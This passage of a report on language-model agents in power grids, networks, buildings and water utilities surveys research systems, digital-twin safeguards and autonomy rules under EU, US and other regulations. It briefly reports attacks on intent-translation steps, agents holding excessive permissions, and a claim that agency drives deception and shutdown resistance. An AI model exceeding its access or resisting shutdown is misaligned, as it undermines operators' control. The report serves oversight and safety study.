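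Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, report a lower success rate on a related task. Their GridDebugAgent diagnoses the problems caused when a grid loses a component and looks for a repair. They gave it 39 failures on simulated networks of 14, 30 and 57 buses. It repaired 17 of them (43.6%) and reduced the total number of violations from 497 to 237. It did worse on the larger networks. If the repaired cases had no violations left, the other 22 still had an average of about 11 each, so the agent was probably not close to repairing most of them.

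The two success rates can't be used to rank the systems because the cases and permitted repairs differ. Some of the 22 may have had no solution. But the result shows that an agent with access to reliable calculations can still fail to find a repair, and a control room would need a plan for when that happens.

The system built by Rojas and colleagues reports a number only if a trusted tool calculated it and it passed a separate check. The language model interprets the request, chooses the tools and explains the result. If the check fails, the system tries again a limited number of times and then reports that it has no answer. In a test on charging electric cars, a language model that wrote the schedule itself left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much of the requested energy undelivered as one that called an optimiser. The version with the optimiser matched the best possible schedule, so the optimiser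 did the numerical work and the model made the optimiser easier to use.

Other systems give the model an even smaller role. *Grid-Mind* (2026) drafts studies of what would happen if a new generator or large customer connected to the grid. It chose the right tool 84% of the time in 50 test scenarios. In *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration for Real-Time Optimal Power Flow* (2026), a language model comments on a conventional learned controller's decisions during training. The controller then stops learning and runs the simulated grid by itself, so the language model has no autonomy during operation.

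Al-Refai and colleagues find the same weaknesses in much of this work. Researchers check that an agent's answers are feasible but don't prove that the agent cannot take an unsafe step before reaching them. They rarely test the agent with corrupted sensor data, an outdated map of the network, or a tool that stops working. Security is among the least developed areas, even though each tool that makes an agent more accurate also gives an attacker another way to attack it.

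### Communication networks and data centres

In communication networks, the main use is translating an operator's goal from ordinary language into network settings. LUMI, an early example that Al-Refai and colleagues discuss, first drafts the goal in a structured language called Nile for a person to review, then compiles it into a configuration.

Ordinary language leaves out details. "Give the hospital priority" doesn't specify which of the hospital's traffic is urgent or whose connection may slow down to make room, so a valid configuration can still do something the operator didn't want. INTENDER, a project that tests the security of such systems, found that attackers can also target the step that translates instructions into configurations.

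An agent that manages a network may also depend on it. Al-Refai and colleagues cite a benchmark in which language models directed drones over a simulated 6G connection. The best models completed nearly all their missions under normal conditions, but their robustness scores fell by 30–40% when the connection was poor. A network agent that runs on a distant company's servers could lose contact during the outage it is supposed to repair.

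*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) proposes agents for data centres and the optical networks between them. The agents would act across computing, cooling and energy, and a simulation would test each action before other software carried it out. The paper describes a reference design rather than a working system.

### Heating and cooling in buildings

Buildings are a useful comparison because mistakes there usually do less harm. If agents had much autonomy over any physical equipment, office thermostats would be a likely example.

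*Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning. None of the studies gave a model an autonomous role in high-risk control, such as emergency ventilation or shutting down a boiler. Four let a model issue commands without approval for low-risk control, such as adjusting comfort temperatures, and at least three of these did so only in simulation.

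Four papers reported pilots in real buildings, and none reported sustained routine use. Neubauer and colleagues judged that no study was ready for industry to adopt, three were close to ready, and 63 were still at the research stage. Of the 15 papers on control, 12 relied entirely on simulation. One study of a hospital's cooling plant is presented as a field study, but its methods section describes a simulator calibrated to the plant.

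The strongest evidence from a real building comes from the Office-in-the-Loop experiment, in which a language model set an office's temperature using heat maps, sensor readings and comments from the people working there. It cut energy use by 47.9% over two periods totalling about seven and a half weeks. The saving is large, but it comes from one programme, and a bad decision in an office makes people uncomfortable, which is far less serious than a town losing power.

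The office experiment also shows how much the count of autonomous systems depends on definitions. Neubauer and colleagues class it as human-in-the-loop, although they also say the model issues the setpoints. A reviewer who put more weight on what sends the command could count it as autonomous. Only one reviewer did the coding, so it is unknown how often a second would have disagreed.

The review covers papers indexed by the end of March 2026, many of which used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so its results show what researchers had tried and published by then, not what current models could do. Better models would still not fix the main gap, which is the lack of safeguards around the model. Neubauer and colleagues say that an autonomous high-risk role would need software that enforces physical limits, a fixed fallback controller and independent sensors to monitor the result, and they found none of these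 in the prototypes.

The table puts the main examples together, along with WaterAdmin, the water system described earlier.

| System | Stage | What the language model does |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's network agents | Deployed | Diagnose faults and request prepared playbooks |
| Office-in-the-Loop | Pilot | Acts by setting office temperatures, with feedback from occupants |
| PowerChain | Test on a real utility's data | Drafts analyses |
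| GAIA | Research system | Advises dispatchers |
| LUMI | Research system | Drafts network configurations |
| Grid-Agent | Simulation | Acts on a copy of the grid |
| GridDebugAgent | Simulation | Drafts repairs, which a solver checks |
| Grid-Mind | Simulation | Drafts connection studies |
| WaterAdmin | Simulation | Supplies forecasts to an optimiser, which sets the pumps |
| Cruzes's design for data centres | Proposal | Would act after a simulated test |

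### From a proposal to a physical action

In many of these designs, the language model proposes a command, a simulator tests it, fixed rules check the result, and a conventional controller carries it out. Al-Refai and colleagues found versions of this separation between model and equipment in power systems, robotics and communication networks. They call it the strongest evidence in their survey that unrestricted autonomy is not yet viable in critical infrastructure. I think it is better evidence of what engineers consider prudent, since none of these groups saw an unrestricted agent fail on real equipment.

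The simulator is often a digital twin, a software model kept up to date with data from the real equipment. For *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, Xia (2026) built prototypes for factories. In these, the twin gives the agent a description of the current state and a set of functions through which the agent's output can reach the machines.

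Suppose a storm brings down one of the two lines that supply a town. The other line now carries 112% of its rating, which it can do for 15 minutes before it overheats. The timings and limits below are invented, except for the model's time of six seconds, which is roughly the fastest average in the Grid-Agent tests.

1. **Proposal, 0 to 6 seconds.** The model reads the state of the network and proposes closing switch 7, so that a neighbouring line can supply part of the town.
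2. **Simulation, 6 to 8 seconds.** The digital twin takes new readings, because the ones the model used are now six seconds old. It calculates that the overloaded line would fall to 85% of its rating and the neighbouring line would rise to 95%.
3. **Rules, a few milliseconds.** Ordinary software confirms that the agent may use switch 7, that no crew is working on either line, and that every line and voltage would stay within its limits.
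4. **Action, 8 to 10 seconds.** A conventional controller closes the switch and measures the flow on both lines. If the neighbouring line exceeds its limit, the controller opens the switch again.

A model that responds in 10 seconds is fast enough here, and so is one that takes 20. If the line could carry the extra load for only five seconds, both would respond too late, and automatic protection equipment would have to disconnect the line. The fixed rules therefore have to include the time available, and the software should discard any proposal that arrives too late to help.

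The weak point is the simulator. Suppose past comparisons show that the real flow can be up to 8% higher than the twin predicts. If the twin predicts that the neighbouring line will carry 95% of its rating, the real flow could reach 0.95 × 1.08 = 102.6%. To keep the real flow at or below 100%, the rule must reject any command with a predicted flow above 100 / 1.08 = 92.6%, including this one. The model might then propose closing the switch and also discharging a battery in the town, which brings the prediction down to 91%.

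A margin works only for errors of a known size. If a crew disconnected a third line yesterday and nobody updated the twin, the prediction could be wrong by far more than 8%. The software can catch many such errors by using the twin to calculate the present flows and comparing them with sensor readings before it tests any command. If the two differ by more than a few percent, the agent should lose permission to act until someone finds out why. Xia lists the need for precise digital models as one of the approach's main limits, and says people still have to step in when conditions are critical for safety.

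False sensor readings are harder to catch because both the twin and the rules could rely on them, as the water utility's gateway relied on the stuck level sensors. Protection equipment that measures the current on its own line gives some defence, as long as the agent cannot change the equipment's settings.

Grid-Agent's rollback also works fully only in a simulator. On a real grid, reopening switch 7 would not restart a factory that had lost power in the meantime.

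### Crises outside the training data

Engineers can prepare for an emergency like the storm. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) focus more on crises that nobody has modelled, such as an electricity failure that disables communications, which then slows repairs to the grid. They argue that AI systems can handle variation that resembles their training data, but that in new conditions they may do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. They propose bounded autonomy, in which the system acts alone only within limits that people set. These limits matter most in a crisis because the system's training data is least relevant then.

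They propose four arrangements and expect one facility to use several of them:

- no routine human involvement, for tasks such as balancing electrical load within milliseconds
- a person who supervises and can take over, for maintenance and steady operation
- a person who must approve each action, for restoring service after a failure
- people who set the goals and limits, for crises and disaster recovery.

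Their argument is mostly conceptual, but GAIA provides some evidence for it. Al-Refai and colleagues report that in rare events GAIA's recommendations could be correct but late or lacking in urgency, so a dispatcher who relied on it would get less help in those events than in routine operation.

However, people may be too slow to authorise some actions. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) describes a "governance latency gap", which arises when a system has to act faster than anyone can judge or authorise the action. For example, a grid may have only milliseconds to isolate a substation under cyberattack before the failure spreads, while approval procedures take minutes or longer. Sharma and Pursiainen partly accept this argument. They would leave people out of the fastest decisions, and they note that stress and too much information impair human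 judgement in a crisis.

The need to respond within milliseconds doesn't justify giving language models more autonomy. If a substation has to be isolated within 50 milliseconds, a model that needs six seconds is 120 times too slow. Fixed rules and simple protection devices can act in that time, but Yazdinejad and colleagues don't count such systems as agentic, because they follow instructions that people wrote beforehand. Yazdinejad and colleagues also say that fully agentic defence remains largely conceptual.

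The reply is stronger for events that last seconds or minutes. Suppose an attack reaches 40 substations. An operator who needs 30 seconds to assess each one would take 20 minutes, while 40 copies of an agent could assess them all in a few seconds. But the copies could also all make the same mistake and cause the blackout that the attacker wanted.

A utility could use that speed without accepting all of the risk by deciding in advance what agents may do during an attack. For example, it could let them disconnect the computers at up to three substations from outside networks, but require a person's approval for any more. Yazdinejad and colleagues describe similar limits in current practice, where automated defences are typically allowed to block or reroute network traffic but need human authorisation to operate physical switches or change the logic of protection equipment. They also recommend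 bounded autonomy for future systems, with set thresholds for involving a person and records that investigators can check afterwards. Sharma and Pursiainen would also have people set the limits, so their disagreement with Yazdinejad and colleagues is fairly narrow and concerns which actions can wait for a person's approval.

### Losing the ability to run things by hand

All these designs assume that someone can take over. In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment published on 3 December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) doubt that this will remain true. They write that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than they can protect against the risks. They also expect AI to gradually replace workers, which would give people fewer chances to intervene in time or reverse course.

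Pendleton and colleagues want protections in place now because they expect changes to become very expensive once operators depend on the technology. They compare the situation with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since.

This seems to conflict with the finding that almost no published agent controls real equipment, partly because the Carnegie study covers AI in general, including systems without a language model. Operators may also be using unpublished agents. In any case, a company can lose skilled staff without giving an agent any formal authority. If an agent drafts every switching plan and engineers only approve them, the engineers may eventually be unable to write one.

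The loss of skilled workers could begin before agents are ready to replace them. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, warns that training and career paths could collapse if employers merely assume that permanent automation is coming. The shortage would then appear years later, when experienced staff retire.

At the water utility, the fallback is a conventional controller that follows a schedule written by staff. After five years with the agent, the schedule may no longer match the town's demand, so the controller could drain the tank even while working as designed. The people who knew how to revise the schedule may also have left by then.

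The utility could check for this by running the pumps without the agent one night a month. With five night operators, each would get two or three such nights a year. This would also test the schedule against real demand, though the pumps would use a little more electricity on those nights. If the staff no longer felt able to run the pumps safely without the agent, the utility would find out on a mild night instead of during a fire.

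## What do current rules require of agents in critical infrastructure?

Current rules rarely set a maximum degree of autonomy for agents in critical infrastructure. The main binding law, the European Union's AI Act, sorts AI systems by the harm they could cause, and its requirements for infrastructure take effect on 2 December 2027. In the United States, federal agencies have published detailed advice about agents, but operators don't have to follow it. For now, the water utility can mostly choose the limits in its specification.

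Operators also have older duties that apply whether or not they use AI. For example, America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to their computer and automated systems. An agent that can change pump speeds belongs in that assessment, although the law doesn't mention agents.

### What the AI Act counts as a safety component

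Apart from outright bans, the AI Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. In infrastructure, these are AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The rules impose duties on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and on the deployer, which uses it. If the water utility buys its agent, the seller is the provider and the utility is the deployer. If the utility builds its own agent on another company's model, it is usually both.

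The Act has no separate category for agents. Its definition of an AI system covers varying levels of autonomy, so an agent is high-risk under the same conditions as any other system. A 2026 amendment names "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the outside bodies that assess some high-risk systems. The list has no code for infrastructure, where providers check their own compliance.

That amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026 and revised the definition of a safety component. A component qualifies in either of two cases:

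1. Its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.
2. Its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property.

Systems used only for the non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation, automation or convenience don't qualify as high-risk, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The provider determines a system's intended purpose, so without this exception a company could avoid the high-risk category by describing a dangerous controller as an energy-saving tool.

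The EU's executive took a narrower view two months before the amendment. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a system is a safety component in infrastructure only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity. It must do so through one of six functions:

- detecting dangerous situations
- detecting the need for essential maintenance
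- preventing harm
- controlling or limiting harm
- reducing the consequences of harm
- supervising another safety system.

The table shows some of the Commission's examples. The two on electricity come from the European Commission's help pages for the Act.

| AI system | High-risk? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes | It is a safety component in water distribution |
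| Monitors road traffic and adjusts the traffic lights | Yes | It directly limits physical harm |
| Translates between a transport control centre and drivers | Yes | It contributes to safe operation |
| Analyses traffic flow without triggering changes that affect safety | No | It provides information but no direct protection |
| Warns a grid control centre of a likely outage | No | It is one precaution among several, and staff decide what to do |
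| Forecasts electricity demand | No | Other systems handle safety |

The translation tool is high-risk even though it controls no equipment, so autonomy doesn't determine the classification. But it can matter in closer cases. The outage warning system falls outside the high-risk category partly because it doesn't act by itself.

Some of the examples are hard to reconcile. Detecting the need for maintenance is one of the six safety functions, yet a system that predicts road maintenance is not high-risk because other safeguards exist. The European Commission tells assessors to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm, but a pressure sensor may have backups too. The Commission describes its examples as open to revision, and they need revising now that the definition has changed.

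The draft adds a condition that could exclude many utilities. An AI system would be high-risk under this heading only if its user is a "critical entity", an organisation that a member state has identified as critical under a 2022 directive on resilience. The same agent could therefore be high-risk at a city's water utility but not at a small town's. A provider may not know which customers are critical entities, because that status can be confidential. The Commission says a critical entity can require compliance in its contract without revealing why.

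This interpretation is not binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The two water agents

Suppose an EU member state has identified a water utility as a critical entity, and the utility uses an agent to simulate a pump outage and show the result to an engineer. The agent is probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act, because it informs a person and does not directly protect the infrastructure. Even a system on the Act's high-risk list can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares material for a human assessment. The provider must document that conclusion.

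The answer could change even if the agent gained no new permissions. If the utility started relying on the advising agent to warn staff of dangerously low pressure, the agent would be doing much the same job as the Commission's pressure sensor.

In the second deployment, the agent changes pump speeds. If the provider says the agent's purpose is to keep pressure within safe limits, the agent controls a physical risk and is high-risk under both the amended definition and the draft guidelines. If its purpose is to save electricity, the draft guidelines would exclude it as an optimiser. The amended definition, which is binding, still includes it if a malfunction would endanger people, for example by draining the water that the utility keeps for fighting fires.

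Whether a malfunction of the agent would endanger anyone depends on whether the gateway's checks count. Under the rules the utility added after the draining-tank example, the agent can't draw the tank down into its fire reserve through speed changes alone. A provider could therefore argue that the agent's failure endangers nobody, and the Commission's advice to consider backups would support this. But the definition doesn't specify whether to assume the other safeguards are working when assessing a component's failure, and a regulator could reasonably object that every safeguard fails sometimes.

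If the provider's argument succeeded, the gateway would be the component that keeps people safe. But the gateway applies fixed rules written by people, and the Act's recitals exclude such software from the definition of AI, so a well-designed system could contain no high-risk AI. This result is defensible because engineers already know how to assure simple software, but the Act's duties on oversight and records would no longer apply to an agent that runs a town's pumps.

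The argument is weaker for starting and stopping pumps, where the agent's mistake could still cause harm if an operator approves a request that drains the tank. A utility that wants to avoid a dispute should treat the acting agent as high-risk.

### Human oversight and records

Article 14, the part of the Act that deals most directly with autonomy, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) write in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* that a more autonomous agent triggers proportionately stronger oversight requirements. The Act forbids no level of autonomy, and Sharma and Pursiainen note that it permits fully automated operation. They add that oversight can include built-in constraints that the system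 cannot override, and the gateway fits that description.

The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state. The stop button in the utility's specification should meet this last requirement, because it transfers control of the pumps to the conventional controller.

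Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each action of an infrastructure agent. It also sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch bad requests, although people often approve dangerous ones. The word "effectively" in the article gives a regulator some basis for asking how often a utility's operators catch bad requests, and the utility could answer if it had tested them with fake requests.

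Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. At the utility, a night operator who must call a manager before stopping the agent would probably lack that authority.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and deployers must generally keep the logs for at least six months. The gateway's log of requests, checks, commands and results would supply much of this record. The utility may need to keep its logs longer for its own purposes. For example, if the agent's small changes leave the summer schedule unsuitable for winter, investigators would want records from both seasons.

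Other duties cover risk management, technical documentation, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and the reporting of serious incidents. A utility that builds its own agent can't meet them all alone, because it knows little about the model. The amended Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Without such an agreement, the utility might not learn that the model had changed since it was last tested.

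When someone turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must normally give the new provider documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. The original provider has no such duty if it clearly specified beforehand that its system was not to be made high-risk. A utility should therefore read the supplier's terms before it connects a general-purpose agent to a pump.

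### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties for infrastructure were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The date for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules is 2 August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, describes the Act as partly in application, with full effect in 2028.

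Providers and deployers of any AI system, including both water agents, must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, taking into account how and on whom they use it. The amendment makes clear that they don't have to guarantee that staff reach a particular level of knowledge.

The rules are more lenient for systems already in service. If the utility starts its agent in November 2027, the high-risk duties will apply only if the agent's design changes significantly on or after 2 December. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include the agents of some publicly run utilities, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

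This rule suits a machine that stays the same for twenty years better than an agent whose provider replaces the model every few months. Giving the advising agent a tool that changes pump speeds would surely count as a significant change. It is less clear whether replacing the model but keeping the same tools would count, even though the new model could behave differently enough to make old test results useless. Unless regulators settle this, operators will have an incentive to install agents before the deadline and describe every later update as minor.

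If a manufacturer built the agent into the pump itself as a safety component, the rules for machinery would apply instead. The amendment moved machinery out of the AI Act's ordinary procedure, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### US advice on operational technology

The US government's main advice on AI in physical infrastructure is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it on 3 December 2025 with the National Security Agency, the FBI, and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. The document is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure but doesn't bind them.

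The agencies' clearest statement on language models is that these "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. This limit applies to safety decisions regardless of how autonomous the agent is overall.

How the limit applies to the water agent depends on what counts as a safety decision. When the agent requests a 5-point cut in pump speed, the gateway determines whether the cut is safe, so the utility's design is consistent with the advice. The design would clearly conflict with the advice if the agent could override the pressure limits during a fire.

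The agencies also want operators to consider whether an established technology would do the job without AI. For the water utility, that means comparing the agent with a conventional optimiser that sets pump speeds from a demand forecast. If the optimiser saves nearly as much electricity, the agent adds risk for little benefit.

Their worked example is much more cautious than the water agent that takes actions. A fictional operator wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, aiming to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. Staff would still plan the repairs, and the main risk is that they replace a part too early. The requirements include keeping false alarms rare, since frequent ones tire operators and distract them from real problems.

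Much of the remaining advice concerns suppliers and staff. Operators should find out where a supplier hosts its models and whether the product works without a constant internet connection. They should be able to switch AI features off, and suppliers should tell them if the AI might give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Staff should keep the skills to run equipment by hand and learn to check AI output against other evidence, including separate sensors and their own senses. For example, a water operator could read a pressure gauge at the pump when the agent reports an unusual value.

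### US and allied advice on agents

On 1 May 2026, CISA and agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand released guidance specifically about agents based on language models. It limits autonomy more directly than the AI Act does. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. The guidance is voluntary and covers organisations that design, sell or operate agents.

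It recommends "graduated autonomy", where an agent starts with few permissions and gains more as operators learn its limitations. Continuous evaluation should determine when to expand or withdraw its permissions. The water utility could begin with speed changes of 1 percentage point on a single pump, move to 5 points after several months without a problem, and return to 1 point after a failure.

Several other recommendations match parts of the utility's design:

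- People should be able to monitor and interrupt the agent, approve important steps, and audit and reverse its actions afterwards.
- Agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to their own logs.
- In uncertain situations, an agent should stop and refer the problem to a person.
- The system should check permissions each time the agent acts, because an approval given at start-up may no longer be valid.

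The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve when the stakes are high. Relying on several agents deserves more caution, because agents that run on the same model may make the same mistakes. For a pump, a check against an independent sensor would be more useful.

The rule about low-risk tasks is also hard to apply. According to the guidance, agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure, where even a routine task can have serious effects. A strict reading would rule out an agent that sets pump speeds, but the guidance also advises restricting permissions, so it might allow such an agent if its worst permitted action is harmless. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave somewhat more permissive advice, which was to begin with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges, leaving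 room for riskier uses later.

### State laws

Montana's Right to Compute Act, which the governor signed in April 2025, sets binding but light requirements for deployers when a critical AI system controls all or part of a critical infrastructure facility. The deployer must develop a reasonable risk management policy, taking into account a recognised framework such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A plan the deployer has prepared under federal requirements also satisfies the law.

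The law applies when an AI system controls critical infrastructure, so it would be more likely to cover the water agent that acts than the one that advises. But it doesn't require the deployer to limit the agent's actions or have a person approve them. A utility could comply by writing a sensible document and still give the agent far too much freedom.

SB 833, a California bill from the same year, was much stricter. It would have required state agencies in charge of critical infrastructure to have a person monitor an AI system in real time, and review and approve its plans or actions before they took effect. The bill did not become law in 2025. If the same rule applied to the water utility, a person would have to approve every small speed change, including those that the gateway can already keep within safe limits.

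### Autonomy levels in nuclear power and aviation

Regulators in nuclear power and aviation have gone further in describing autonomy. In its 2023 strategic plan for AI, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set out "notional" levels for nuclear activities:

| Level | Who makes the decision |
|---|---|
| 0 | People, without AI |
| 1 (insight) | People, with help from a machine |
| 2 (collaboration) | People, with a machine playing a larger part |
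| 3 (operation) | A machine, under human supervision |
| 4 (fully autonomous) | A machine, without human intervention |

The Commission uses these levels to plan its work, because it expects that more autonomous uses may need closer review. The levels don't permit or forbid anything, so a reactor operator can't cite level 3 as permission to let an agent adjust equipment. The operator's licence and the ordinary safety regulations still apply.

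On this scale, the advising water agent would be at level 1 or 2. The acting agent would be at level 3 for small speed changes and level 2 for starting pumps, where a person makes the decision.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses three main levels in its guidance on machine learning. At level 1, AI assists a person. At level 2, people and AI work as a team, and the AI can carry out some decisions under human authority. At level 3, the AI decides and acts with much less human involvement. Level 3 is divided in two by whether a person can override the system. The agency's 2024 concept paper gives developers guidance for levels 1 and 2 only. In the paper, the evidence that developers should provide depends on the level. At level 2, for instance, they should do more work on how people and AI share tasks.

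Using levels this way is more practical than using them as simple labels, because a developer learns what it has to demonstrate. The guidance is not law, but under the AI Act amendment, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain detailed aviation rules for AI safety components. Those requirements include human oversight proportionate to the system's autonomy.

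### Singapore and Britain

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and covers organisations in any sector that deploy agents. It recommends that, before deployment, they choose suitable uses and limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data. It also recommends that they define when a person's approval is required, test and monitor the agent, and explain its limits to users.

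Limiting an agent's powers in advance is close to what the water utility did when it wrote its specification. The Singapore framework leaves the numbers to the organisation, so the utility can't use it to determine whether 5 percentage points an hour is a safe limit. The safe limit depends on the size of the tank, so no general framework could specify it.

In 2025 Ofgem, the British energy regulator, published guidance on the ethical use of AI. In it, Ofgem relies on existing laws and licence conditions, and asks companies to manage AI in proportion to the risk. A network company that let an agent cause an outage would therefore be responsible for it under its ordinary duties, and no separate limit would apply to the agent's autonomy.

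### Proving afterwards what an agent did

When a US lender refuses credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations require it to give the applicant reasons that accurately describe the factors it considered. This applies even if several agents contributed to the refusal.

Guda and colleagues describe using agents to check the identity of applicants for a credit product. The agents resolved about four in five cases the same day, whereas manual processing had taken several days. But some tool-call logs could not be traced to the applicants' cases, and an outdated policy in the agents' document store led them to demand unnecessary checks from some customers. Internal audits and observation of the live system exposed these failures, which attack tests had missed.

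The agents also used service accounts (logins for software) with far more access than their tasks needed, and reviewers found permissions that nobody could justify. Guda and colleagues conclude that firms must be able to reconstruct each decision from its case number, including which agent supplied which factor. They describe only one deployment, which they built themselves, but the legal duty doesn't depend on their experience.

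Even in finance, some official guidance omits agents. US banking regulators revised their model risk guidance in April 2026 and excluded generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, leaving them to banks' general risk management. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI*, a research paper that creates no duties, proposes assessing the deployed system rather than the model, including what the system can access and what authority it holds. It also distinguishes control over permitted actions from control over outcomes, a difference the draining-tank example illustrated.

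A complete record would help the water utility explain such an incident and correct its rules, but it would not refill the tank. Infrastructure operators therefore also need limits that apply before an agent acts.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who it covers, and when | What it governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding, but infrastructure duties apply from 2 December 2027 | Providers and deployers of AI safety components in listed infrastructure | Safety, security, records and oversight, which must be proportionate to autonomy |
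| EU AI Act, staff knowledge | Binding and in application | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Training and understanding |
| CISA and partners on operational technology | Voluntary | Infrastructure operators that add AI to physical systems | Safety and security, with language models kept out of safety decisions |
| CISA and partners on agents | Voluntary | Organisations that build, sell or use agents | Security and autonomy |
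| US nuclear autonomy levels | Planning categories | The regulator, when it prepares to review uses of AI | Description of autonomy |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Binding | Deployers whose AI controls a critical facility | Risk management policy |
| European aviation levels | Guidance | Developers seeking approval for machine learning | Safety evidence, which depends on the level |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Voluntary | Organisations that deploy agents | Autonomy, access and accountability |
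| Ofgem's guidance on AI | Guidance alongside binding licence duties | British energy companies that use AI | Risk management |
| US credit law | Binding | Lenders that refuse credit | Accurate reasons, and the records needed to support them |

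## Should the law limit agents by their degree of autonomy?

Existing law sorts AI systems mainly by the harm they could cause. Several researchers want the law to consider autonomy itself, so that an agent would face a limit, a test or a different liability rule once it could do enough without a person. They disagree about what counts as autonomy, and nobody can yet measure some of the criteria they propose.

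### A cap on consecutive actions

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) proposes capping how many actions an agent may take in a row before a person has to step in. The paper is mainly about agents that could cause human extinction or an irreversible global catastrophe, but it envisages a separate cap for each type of agent.

An agent affects the world through its actions, and developers can leave plainly dangerous ones, such as launching a nuclear weapon, out of its tools. Osogami argues that a long series of the remaining actions can still lead to disaster, even if each is acceptable on its own. Ideally a regulator would watch for dangerous conditions in the world, but nobody can list or observe everything that might precede a global catastrophe. Osogami therefore limits the length of the series.

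If experience shows that every sequence of up to *T* − 1 actions carries very low risk, the agent may take *T* actions in a row. Once there is enough evidence that sequences of *T* actions also carry very low risk, the cap can rise to *T* + 1. Developers or deployers would send a regulator a description of the permitted actions, the proposed cap, an explanation of how actions count towards it, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. Osogami says this is intended to slow the growth of autonomy.

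Some existing rules use computing power as the trigger instead. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A common estimate multiplies the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the words or word parts in its training data, and then by six. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, that gives:

6 × (4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>

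Osogami accepts that this number predicts the abilities of similarly built models fairly well. But agents get much of their reasoning ability from computation they do while running, which is harder to regulate. An agent can store a result and reuse it later, several copies can work on one problem without knowing about each other, and an agent can train itself on its own solutions so that it needs little computation the next time. A simpler defect is that a training threshold treats the water utility's advising agent and acting agent alike, because both run on the same model.

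The step from *T* − 1 to *T* is hard to justify. An agent with 20 possible actions has about 10 trillion possible sequences of length ten, so the evidence can cover only a sample of them. One more action can also matter far more than the ones before it. For example, if a tank is just above its fire reserve, the next cut in pump speed does the damage.

Osogami also wants a sequence to be acceptable from any normal starting point, because the regulator can't observe the starting point. This requirement makes sense for a global catastrophe. In a water network, however, it leaves out the most useful information available, which is the tank's starting level. The same three cuts are harmless with the tank at 90% and dangerous at 61%.

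The cap also assumes that a person who steps in actually checks the agent's work. The water agent already has such a cap, since it must wait for a review after six speed changes. An operator who approves ten reviews without reading them has allowed 60 unsupervised changes, although the longest unsupervised sequence on record is six.

### Four rules based on measured agency

Boddy and Joseph, who proposed the agency sliders, would regulate an agent's tendencies instead of counting its actions. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, they argue that agency causes behaviour such as deception and resistance to shutdown, and is separate from intelligence. If so, a regulator could allow very capable agents and restrict only their agency. They suggest four ways to do this, modelled on crash tests, industry-specific rules, car insurance and emission standards.

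| Tool | How it would work | What someone must measure | Does the measurement exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
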